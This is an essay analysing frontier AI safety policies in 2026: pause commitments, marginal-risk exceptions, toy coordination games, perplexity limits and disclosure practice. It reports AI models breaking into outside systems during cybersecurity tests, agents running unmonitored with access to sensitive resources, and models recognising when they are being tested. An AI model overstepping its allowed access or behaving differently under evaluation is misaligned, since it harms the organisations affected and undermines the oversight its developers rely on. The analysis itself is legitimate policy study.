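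"Highly capable" is a demanding standard. In the July 2026 version, a model meets it if Anthropic's models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. A model also meets it if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further. If a year of normal progress multiplied a model's effective compute by 9, a year at double speed would multiply it by 81. Anthropic also made clear in July that it would not count AI that merely kept progress from slowing down, even if progress would have been far slower without it. A laboratory could therefore have AI do most of its research without triggering either promise, as long as its overall pace held steady and it still needed some of its researchers.

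Most of the other revisions since February concern oversight and definitions. In April, version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause in situations the appendix does not cover. The July version states that in such cases the company would "strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. Readers had asked for clarification, and it is useful, but a company can always consider pausing without such a statement.

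### Was Anthropic right to drop the pause?

Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the original idea and joined Anthropic full-time in 2025, led the rewrite. His main complaint about the old policy was that its later stages included impossible requirements. Anthropic might have had to stop developing models for years to protect model weights against the best-resourced governments. Staff had worked hard on the ASL-3 safeguards because the goal was ambitious but achievable, and Karnofsky thought impossible goals did not motivate people in this way.

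Karnofsky also worried that the rule was distorting Anthropic's judgement of its own models. Staff had a strong reason to find that a model hadn't crossed a threshold, because admitting that it had could stop the company's work. He didn't believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions, but said he had felt the pressure. Some evidence supports his concern. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work. It admitted that ruling this out had become increasingly difficult and that its assessments were "more subjective than we would like". Nothing shows that commercial pressure affected the result, but it could affect a judgement this subjective.

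Karnofsky's third argument was that a company may lose confidence that a model is safe before it can prove that the model is dangerous. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer show that the biological risk was low, and nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused as soon as it lost confidence would therefore have little evidence to persuade governments and competitors to pause too. This is a good reason not to expect a pause to alarm the world, but a weaker reason not to pause, since the burden of proof was placed on the developer so that it would act before the evidence of danger was compelling.

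Mowshowitz agreed that Anthropic was better off announcing the change early than breaking its promise once it became inconvenient, but he objected that people had relied on the promise. Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher, had told a critic online that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and called such criticism lazy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to back out. Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic had benefited from this impression and now had to accept that people would trust its promises less.

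Anthropic's defenders reply, correctly, that the company always reserved the right to revise the policy, and the exception for competitors was in the text. But Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the new version, conceded that much of the original text and many employees' statements had made the promises look far more ironclad than they were, and that this deserved criticism. Habryka himself thought the old policy was unworkable and didn't want Anthropic to pause just because of it. The two sides disagreed less about whether the rule made sense than about what Anthropic owed the people who had believed in it.

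Mowshowitz also objected to the substance of the new rule. The old exception applied only if another developer had reached the dangerous level first or was about to. He argued that Anthropic was now willing to get there first. He is mostly right. The appendix would still require Anthropic to wait if it had a highly capable model and a clear lead, but few companies in a close race could be sure of such a lead. The appendix does not apply to less capable models.

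Chris Painter of METR was concerned about losing clear thresholds for pausing development. He warned that without them, danger might rise slowly without any single moment that triggers an alarm.

Williams and Freund viewed the change negatively at first but more favourably as they studied it. In their account, Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise and use the exception, which would tempt it to understate how much risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and offer more transparency instead. They preferred the third option, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They also valued the risk reports, which cover some models that only staff can use.

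They still thought dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they feared other companies would copy the weaker rule without the added transparency. They also thought Anthropic could have kept more commitments that did not depend on its rivals, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or board approval for releasing models above a certain level.

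Their list of options leaves out a shorter pause. Anthropic's argument about falling behind is strongest for a training pause that might last years, and much weaker for delaying a release by a few weeks to finish a filter. The company could have kept its promise to delay releases while dropping its promise to pause training. Its current plan includes maintaining ASL-3 safeguards against biological weapons, whatever other companies do. But Williams and Freund point out that the policy no longer makes clear whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to meet that commitment.

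### Can every company cite the others?

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to that already posed by other available models. If a rival's model already gives terrorists everything they need, holding back a similar one may not protect anyone. An exception for marginal risk lets a company consider this when deciding whether to hold a model back. One objection is that every company can use the others' models to justify weaker safeguards, so that all of them lower their safeguards together.

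A calculation shows when the objection holds. Suppose a determined attacker tries all n available models, and each model's safeguards have an independent 10% chance of failing. The chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.9^n, and withdrawing one model lowers that chance by 0.1 × 0.9^(n−1).

| Models available | Chance that at least one fails | Reduction from withdrawing one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10 percentage points |
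| 2 | 19% | 9 points |
| 5 | 41% | 6.6 points |
| 10 | 65% | 3.9 points |

Suppose also that each company may add no more than 5 percentage points of risk. A company alone in the market would have to hold its model back. In a market with ten models, each company could correctly claim to add only 3.9 points, so all ten could stay on sale even though the total risk was 65%. The gap between the risk each model adds and the total is even wider if the same jailbreak works on every model, because withdrawing one model would not reduce the risk, while withdrawing all of them would eliminate it.

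An exception's wording can limit the damage it does. OpenAI may lower its safeguards only if it has rigorously confirmed that a rival has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim. Two companies with this clause could not keep undercutting each other, because each would have to keep its safeguards more protective than the other's.

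A third company without such a clause could still lead both of them to weaken their safeguards. If OpenAI's filter stopped 95% of attacks and a careless rival's stopped 70%, OpenAI could let its rate fall to 71% and remain more protective. The condition on overall risk should prevent such a large drop, but OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met, and any one company's contribution to overall risk looks small in a crowded market.

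Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it assesses ordinary safeguards. The requirements to announce the change and keep stronger safeguards than the rival's appear only in the clause on formally lowering the standard. If the group took a rival's weak filter into account when deciding what was "sufficient", the company might never need that clause and could release the model without an announcement.

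Anthropic's 2024 exception had no minimum tied to the rival's safeguards, so two companies with that wording could each have kept lowering their safeguards in response to the other. Its current policy sets a minimum in one area, the ASL-3 safeguards for biological and chemical weapons, and otherwise relies on procedure. If Anthropic decides that industry-wide risk is high and justifies going ahead partly by its small share of that risk, it must publish an analysis of its competitors, the benefits of continuing and its efforts to get governments to act. If that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Publication makes a bad decision more embarrassing, but the decision would still go ahead unless the board or the trust refused approval.

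The two companies also have different defaults when they lack information about their rivals. OpenAI has to confirm that a rival has been careless before it lowers its safeguards, so when it can't tell, the safeguards stay. Anthropic must delay only if it has clear evidence of a lead or strong evidence that its rivals are careful, so when it can't tell, it may continue. Anthropic acknowledges that it often won't have enough information to know which situation it is in, so this difference may matter more than any of the thresholds.

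### One model under three texts

Suppose a company finishes a model in March. Tests show that it would significantly help someone with a science degree to make a known biological weapon. The weights are well protected against theft, but testers can get past the misuse filter in an afternoon, and the engineers need six more weeks to finish it. Ten days earlier, a rival released a similar model with an even weaker filter.

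Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the company could not release the model as it stood. It could release a version that refused every question about biology, if its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer agreed that this was as safe as the finished filter. It could also keep training the next model, because the security was adequate. The rival's release might also let the company lower its standard. Executives would have to decide whether the rival's filter was "equivalent", whether its release posed a serious risk to the world, and whether their own model would add only a little to that risk. If they used this exception, they would have to acknowledge the danger publicly and lobby for regulation.

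Under the July 2026 policy, releasing the model with that filter would break the company's commitment to maintain ASL-3 safeguards, and the rival's conduct would not excuse it. But the policy does not require the company to delay a release that breaks this commitment. The promises in the appendix would not apply either, because they depend on a model being able to replace a research staff, and a model can help a novice make a weapon without that ability. The company would probably wait or block biology questions, because it is able to do either and has a reputation to protect. If it released the model anyway, it would have to explain the decision in a later risk report.

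Under OpenAI's framework, the company could not release the model generally until its leaders accepted that the safeguards were sufficient. Staff could use the model in the meantime, and the Safety Advisory Group could recommend limited release to vetted researchers. To make use of the rival's release, OpenAI would have to test the rival's filter. It could then launch with a filter only slightly better than the rival's, provided it announced the change and judged that the overall risk would not meaningfully rise. Leaders could avoid the announcement by waiting the six weeks.

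The three texts differ much more if the danger is automated AI research. Suppose the March model could do the work of the company's entire research staff, the rival's model could too, and neither company could stop a government from stealing its weights. Anthropic's 2025 policy required security against theft by state-level attackers at this threshold, so the company would have to stop training models this capable unless it used the exception for competitors. OpenAI's framework would call for the company to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards, though it might also allow an exception based on the rival's conduct.

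Under Anthropic's current policy, the company would have no duty to delay. It has no clear lead because of the rival's model, and it can't assume its competitors are safe because the rival's security is poor. If the rival had excellent security, the company would have to stop and catch up.

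## Does holding back help if competitors carry on?

Anthropic held back twice in 2026, although its pause rule did not require it to and its rivals had not promised to do the same. In April it limited who could use a finished model, and in November it put off training the next one.

### The limited release of Claude Mythos

Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing attacks that exploit them. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 but did not offer it to the general public. Instead, it gave access to technology companies and other organisations that maintain widely used software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. The programme, Project Glasswing, included up to $100 million in free use of the model. Anthropic kept using Mythos Preview internally and training its successors. The main cost to the company was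 probably the lost revenue from a general release, which outsiders can only guess at.

The head start lasted a few months at most. By the summer, Anthropic was offering Fable 5 to the public with stricter filters, and officials had found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had similar capabilities. The delay could still have a lasting benefit, because flaws repaired in that time stay repaired whichever company's model an attacker uses.

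With biological weapons, a delay does lasting good only if somebody uses the interval to stockpile vaccines or improve the screening of DNA orders.

### What Anthropic stopped in November

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive announced restrictions in an essay, Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. They apply to different models and activities, though some news reports described them all as a delay to the release of the next model.

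| Decision | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| Training delay of at least six weeks | Pretraining of the next model, moved from November to January | Smaller-scale research |
| Pause in general release | Launches of new frontier models, until misuse filters improve | Sales of current models |
| Limits on internal deployment | Full use of one frontier model by staff, during further testing | Limited use by staff |
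| 14-day waiting period, as an experiment | Use of each new model that "advances the frontier" to improve later ones | Capabilities research with older models |

The training delay was meant to give Anthropic time to improve alignment and better protect its model weights. Amodei said no incident had prompted it. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company's previous pause, which stopped training of unreleased models for several weeks, followed two incidents that came to light in late July.

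Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic is also giving up some of its capacity to build models. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company is moving more than 100 technical employees from the teams responsible for reinforcement learning, pretraining and running the models to safety and security work. Dozens had already moved.

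Investors seemed unworried. Anthropic's shares, which had been listed for eleven days, rose about 7% when trading opened, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). One morning's trading is weak evidence that holding back costs a company little, especially as rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in breaking encryption had circulated that weekend.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much the delay changed. In the comments on StanislavKrym's (2026) forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the next weeks on post-training anyway. Another replied that moving so many researchers was itself a sacrifice. Answering the question requires data on how Anthropic divides its computing power, which is one of three measurements the company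 has offered to publish in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The others are the share of AI research that AI performs and how well the company oversees its agents.

### Two toy games

Whether one company's restraint can lead others to hold back depends on what a company gains by shipping while its rival waits. Two toy games with invented numbers show why. In each game, two companies each decide whether to hold a model back or ship it, and each cares only about its own score, which combines profit and safety.

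| A company's choice | Its rival's choice | Score in the prisoner's dilemma | Score in the stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | Hold | 3 | 4 |
| Ship | Hold | 4 | 3 |
| Hold | Ship | 1 | 1 |
| Ship | Ship | 2 | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a company does better by shipping whether or not its rival ships. Its payoff is 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival ships. Both therefore ship and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

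Making pledges verifiable doesn't solve this problem. If inspectors confirmed that the rival was keeping its promise to hold, the company would know that it could get 4 by shipping. It would then ship unless someone imposed a penalty of more than 1 for doing so.

In the stag hunt, a company that expects its rival to hold also wants to hold, because 4 is better than 3. The only reason to ship is fear that the rival will. If the company thinks its rival will hold with probability q, its average score is:

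- 4q + (1 − q) = 1 + 3q if it holds
- 3q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + q if it ships

Holding is better whenever q, the probability the company assigns to its rival holding, is above one half. A company that puts q at 0.3 expects a payoff of 1.9 from holding and 2.3 from shipping, so it ships. If inspections raise q to 0.9, it expects 3.7 from holding and 2.9 from shipping, so it holds. A verified pledge can therefore be enough here, without any penalty. In the prisoner's dilemma, the expected payoffs are 1 + 2q for holding and 2 + 2q for shipping, so shipping stays ahead by 1 however much the company trusts its rival.

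Verification can help in the prisoner's dilemma if the companies play repeatedly, because each can respond to a broken promise by shipping in every later round. If each round has a probability d of leading to another, holding back throughout earns 3/(1 − d) on average. Breaking the promise earns 4 once and 2 in each later round, for an average total of 4 + 2d/(1 − d). Holding back is at least as good if d is one half or more. But a company that expects its next model to give it a permanent lead has little reason to care about later rounds.

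Competition between AI companies probably resembles different games for different dangers. If a company ships a model with a poor misuse filter, it gains customers while other people bear most of the harm, which is close to the prisoner's dilemma. If it loses control of a model, its own staff and shareholders suffer too, which is closer to the stag hunt if its executives believe the danger is real. A single sceptical company can end mutual restraint. If that company still faces a prisoner's dilemma, it will ship, and a rival that would have preferred to hold back then does better by shipping too.

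Amodei argues that a company can benefit from restraint through what he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. In the prisoner's dilemma, such a benefit would change the result if it were worth more than 1 to the company that holds back.

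The strategy works best for the company in the lead, and Amodei admits that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that the trade is worthwhile, because he considers even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate". He also suspects that some recruits praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about the practice's importance. Neither has measured the effect.

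### How much time a delay gains

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate how long Anthropic's measures would delay more dangerous systems. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the results for two milestones. The first is AI that matches the best human researchers and fully automates AI research, and the second is AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, separately ran the group's latest model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

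| Measure | Research fully automated | Nearly all white-collar work automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

Lifland estimates that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, and thinks this figure is slightly too low.

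A six-week delay gains so much less than a two-week wait because the delay happens only once and research continues during it. Staff can keep improving their training methods in December and use what they learn in the run that starts in January. The two-week wait applies to every new model, and it directly slows the loop in which AI speeds up the creation of better AI. As that loop gets faster, researchers lose more by waiting a fixed number of days for their best tool.

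Even so, a waiting period delays the full automation of research by no more than about its own length, and superintelligence by about two to two and a half times that. Gould and Bostock explain that researchers keep working with the best model they already have, which is only slightly behind the new one.

Lifland generously assumes that the 60- to 90-day wait begins in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. A company that could call an improvement too small to count would lose less time. The model's figures are also medians of wide ranges, and they come from a group that wants a much longer slowdown. They are more useful for comparing the measures than for predicting dates.

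A delay at one company postpones a dangerous capability only if that company would have reached it first, and only until the next company gets there. If Anthropic were two months ahead and delayed by four, the world would gain two months and Anthropic would lose its lead. This is the best argument for requiring a waiting period by law. Amodei proposes an initial mandatory wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could lengthen.

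### Pacing or pausing

The debate over "pacing" is about how fast companies should make AI more capable. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that pacing means taking enough time to make models safe and having outsiders confirm that they are safe, not halting training. He proposed starting with embedded evaluators, then seeking common standards and limits among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordinating with authoritarian governments.

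His November essay turns this into an outline for American legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they started training a frontier model or using it internally. The law would also require outside testing, embedded evaluators and the waiting period. The outline's last principle is to control the pace of frontier development, either by limiting the computing power available for AI research or by blocking models that reach a capability threshold without matching safeguards. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei is open to both but prefers the second because it gives companies a reason to build safer technology.

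The AI Futures Project prefers limits on computing power. A regulator can count chips, while a company that has to argue that its model is safe can write a persuasive argument even if the model is unsafe. But a cap on chips would slow careful and careless companies equally.

Lifland and the rest of the AI Futures Project want the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. The pause would buy time and show China that America was serious about negotiating an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing. The group's *AI 2040* describes a world that delays superintelligence until 2040.

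The group's reasoning depends on how long safety research will take. Amodei believes good choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks making them that small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, so a domestic policy alone can't do it. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, also wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months.

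### What delay could cost

Amodei rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons include the benefits of AI and the risk that authoritarian states would build it first.

Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, about 500,000 more people would die for each month it was delayed. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman call it imperative to keep building smarter AI because it is already accelerating science and helping to find treatments.

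The argument that a pause delays benefits such as new cures is much stronger against a pause of ten years than against one of six weeks. Doctors and scientists can keep using existing models during a pause, and a new drug still has to go through clinical trials. The argument also assumes that going faster would not cause a disaster that destroyed the benefits. Two people who agree about the value of a cure can still disagree about the pause if one puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and the other at 20%.

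The argument about China concerns who would lead if American companies slowed down. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. The AI Futures Project estimates that his waiting period would cause a delay of 3.5 to 5 months. That would use up roughly 30% to 80% of the lead, and a pause of a year or more could use up all of it.

But American restraint may also slow China. Chinese companies train some of their models on the outputs of American ones, and more capable American models are more valuable to steal. Spending six weeks protecting model weights could therefore preserve more of the American lead than it gives up. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China, and he supports three bills that Amodei recommends for that purpose.

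Another argument against stopping alone does not depend on China. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post supposed that AI had an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic developed it quickly and 60% if a less careful company did. On those numbers, Anthropic would make the world more dangerous by dropping out. The arithmetic is right, but the leaders of every AI company can believe that theirs is the most careful. If three companies all reason this way, at least two are wrong and all three keep racing.

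### A limit on how well a model predicts text

A shared limit needs a measure that different companies can use. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman proposed on 30 November that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist had suggested a measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026).

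Perplexity measures how well a pretrained model predicts text. The model reads a new passage and, at each point, gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the average of −ln p over the passage, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Its perplexity is e raised to that loss.

Suppose the model gave four successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. Better models have lower perplexity, and a perplexity of 4 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens.

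Pachocki published OpenAI's figures, although they give competitors a clearer idea of the company's position. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the results for 13 models, all measured on the same private sample of OpenAI's code. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity itself fell by about 2% a year and then by about 14% a year. The faster trend covers less than a year, so a few unusual models could strongly affect it.

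Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), sharing Anthropic's figures and offering to collaborate. But Kaplan had serious doubts about using perplexity as a limit. Perplexity is measured before reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches a model to write working code and solve scientific problems, so it misses much of what makes a model capable. Companies could also manipulate the measure, and a company that reached the limit could keep improving its models with more reinforcement learning.

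*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, by Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) of the AI Futures Project, gives an example of how a company might cheat such a limit. The company could build a very capable model that never used the letter Z. The model would give zero probability to any token containing a Z, so a single such token in the test passage would make its perplexity infinite. An auditor would spot this trick at once but might miss a subtler one. Larsen and colleagues also think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through further training alone.

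They also worry about what happens when a limit ends. Researchers would keep finding better training methods that the company couldn't use in a large run, so progress could jump if the company then broke the limit or someone stole the methods. They still favour the proposal, as long as a reasonable third party judges compliance, because they expect companies to improve on a flawed standard once they have one. Supporting it seems right if perplexity is one of several limits, but a perplexity limit alone would mostly change which kind of training companies spend money on.

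### Can competitors legally agree to wait?

The idea that companies might pause together predates all of these proposals. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes a scheme in which a developer that finds dangerous capabilities in a model pauses some of its work and notifies other developers, who then pause related work. They all resume only after meeting safety thresholds. The loosest version of the scheme relies on public pressure, while stricter versions use an agreement between the companies, a shared auditor or a law.

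Alaga and Schuett identified antitrust law as a particular obstacle. American law prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably, and courts are especially hostile to agreements that limit output. If the leading AI companies agreed not to release better models for three months, customers could argue that the agreement unreasonably restrained trade by limiting output.

A safety motive may not protect companies from antitrust law if they agree to hold back together. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous structures, but the court rejected a defence that treated competition itself as the danger. Companies face less legal risk when they share safety research or develop technical standards that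 each can adopt or ignore.

A company can also wait on its own, as Anthropic did. Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal similarly, with each company adopting the limits individually. Such pledges may be enough if the companies are in a stag hunt, where each will wait if it knows the others are waiting. In a prisoner's dilemma, where each gains by releasing early whatever the others do, the pledges need a penalty, and a private agreement to penalise early release is the kind most likely to be challenged in court. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. Congress could solve the problem by requiring companies to wait, or by exempting narrow safety agreements from antitrust law.

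### What the time is for

In 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Amodei thinks the proposal made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. He compares studying these problems in those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he believes an extra year or two would let them greatly reduce the danger.

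Amodei's own proposals would gain much less than a year. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would gain about four months. If the delay kept growing at the same rate with longer waits, a company would have to wait nearly six months after finishing each model to gain a year. The agency in Amodei's plan could order a wait that long, but Anthropic's experiment lasts only 14 days.

Some uses of the time are easier to check than others. After a limited release such as Mythos Preview's, software companies can count the flaws they have repaired. Testers can measure whether a misuse filter blocks more attacks than it did six weeks earlier, and a hired team can try to steal the model weights. Alignment is much harder to measure, partly because models increasingly detect when they are being tested. Anthropic will extend its training delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January,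 and it will have to rely heavily on its own judgement to assess progress on alignment.

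## What should companies publish, and what should they withhold?

In January 2027, Anthropic will have to decide whether its alignment work has gone far enough to start the delayed training run. Outsiders can judge that decision only from what the company publishes or shows to reviewers. Anthropic can't publish everything, because a complete account of a biological weapons test would help someone build the weapon. But readers have to trust a company a little more whenever it leaves something out.

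### Five kinds of document

| Document | What a reader learns | When it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The company's thresholds, the safeguards they call for and who decides | Independently of any one model, and again after each revision |
| System card | One model's abilities, tests and safeguards | With the model's release |
| Risk report | How much risk the company's models pose, and why the company thinks it acceptable | Every three to six months at Anthropic |
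| Safety roadmap | What the company plans to improve, and whether it met earlier goals | When the company sets, meets or changes a goal |
| Incident report | What went wrong, whom it affected and what the company found out | Days to months after the incident |

California and the European Union now require some of this reporting by law. The rest is voluntary, and publication times vary most for incident reports. Britain's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the limits of a cybersecurity test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, which was its normal practice at the time but no longer is. Anthropic, the model's developer, published its own account, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on 23 October, eleven weeks later.

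Companies usually publish a system card after deciding to release a model, and they publish none for a model that never goes on sale. Risk reports fill part of that gap. Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy, they cover every released model and any internal model that the company has found to pose significantly more risk than earlier ones, either from misalignment or from automated research. Internal models that do large-scale research on their own always count. If Anthropic reaches such a finding between reports, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of the finding, which may come long after staff started using the model.

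### What the August risk report added

Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August 2026, describing its models as they stood on 15 July. The 186-page report covers Model 2, an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5 (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, 2026). Outsiders could not have learned about Model 2 from a system card.

A risk report also gives the company's reasoning. Anthropic split its case on misalignment into eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that monitoring and other barriers would probably prevent a catastrophe from several kinds of misalignment. A critic can accept the first of these and dispute the third, but couldn't do so if the company published only a rating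 of "low". Anthropic also listed its main doubts, such as the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes. It included a review of the argument by Claude, but this is a weak check because Claude is the system under suspicion.

The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that the misalignment rating worsened from "very low" in February to "low". The rating for automated research stayed at "low", but Anthropic was less sure of it because its models had become too capable for the best tests.

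Anthropic also downgraded the verdict it had given itself in February, because for eleven months it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors without its biological weapons filters, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company could have published excellent test results for the filters throughout that period, because the fault was in where it had applied them.

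Anthropic's other admissions included training a production model directly on misaligned behaviour and once running unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz started out sceptical but concluded that the company had revealed much that it did not have to.

### What disclosure achieves

When a company publishes its reasoning, outsiders can find the weak points. In its first risk report, in February, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was low for Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. METR (2026) found in May that the section on this risk did not adequately support its conclusion. METR then updated its review to account for changes Anthropic planned to make to the public text.

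Disclosure also warns people who may be in danger. Anthropic notified the organisations its models had broken into, whereas Hugging Face had to discover for itself that OpenAI's agents had broken in.

Competitors can learn from the warning too. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own failure, according to a letter to Anthropic from US Rep. Casar's office. The review found three break-ins, the earliest of which had gone undetected for about three months. If OpenAI had kept quiet, Anthropic might have taken much longer to start its review.

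Anthropic discovered the fourth break-in in August, partly because it was assembling transcripts to share with METR. Its first search had covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set in which the model had internet access. One of these recorded the break-in, which happened in January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the search that followed. The company scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no further cases as serious.

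Casar's letter is also an example of disclosure informing lawmakers. Casar used Anthropic's answers to argue that the company's own systems might never have caught the incidents. Before deciding whether to require monitoring by law, legislators need to settle whether a company's own systems would catch such incidents.

These benefits all depend on companies publishing their evidence, not just their conclusions. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science of loss of control is too young for outsiders to "verify" companies' safety claims, most of which are too vague to prove or disprove. Researchers at AI companies read their rivals' system cards and risk reports to learn how to train and monitor models, but these documents rarely give enough detail to copy the methods. Independent scientists know even less, although they have weaker reasons than company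 staff to favour speed. Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face inquiry, adds that publishing evidence also exposes evaluators who are incompetent or too friendly to the company.

### Are the reasons for secrecy good ones?

Anthropic's policy allows the company to redact a risk report mainly to meet legal obligations or to protect intellectual property, public safety or privacy. The company must acknowledge each redaction and tries to give a short reason for it. At least 200 employees receive the full text, so many people inside the company could recognize and criticize a misleading public version.

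The most convincing reason to withhold information is that it could help attackers. This clearly applies to a jailbreak that still works or a protocol for making a toxin. It applies much less to general descriptions, and often no longer applies once the company has fixed the problem. When METR published the flaws it had found in Anthropic's internal monitoring, readers learned how fragile the monitoring had been but could do little with the information without access to Anthropic's systems.

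Trade secrets are harder to judge because publishing one may help competitors and speed up a dangerous race. Anyone who wants AI to advance more slowly has reason to let a company hide an efficient training method. But companies could use the same argument to withhold almost anything. It helps to ask what a rival would do with the information. If Anthropic published how often its monitors miss sabotage, rivals could mainly use the figure to improve their own monitors. Companies also disclose commercial information when they see a reason to, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with their perplexity figures.

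Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, suggests that a company could state publicly whether its security against theft is good enough to meet its commitments. It would give the government the details, including its rating on a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND.

Legal exposure is a weaker reason to withhold information, because such secrecy protects the company and not the public. Belfield mentions that companies call their training datasets commercially sensitive, while critics allege that openness could reveal copyrighted material and provide evidence for lawsuits. Lawmakers still have to take legal exposure seriously, since it affects what companies are willing to write down. They could bar courts from using incident reports that a company published in good faith, but this might leave people harmed by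 a model with less evidence for their claims.

The last worry is that a duty to publish bad results gives companies a reason not to look for them. Anthropic received pointed questions from Congress about incidents it had searched for and disclosed. A company that never searched its transcripts would have had nothing to explain. Anthropic went on to search far more transcripts, so this incentive does not always stop companies from looking, but one company's conduct under intense scrutiny is weak evidence about the others. Requiring companies to publish what they searched for, and how, would help because readers could see which companies had not looked.

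### METR's review of the misalignment claim

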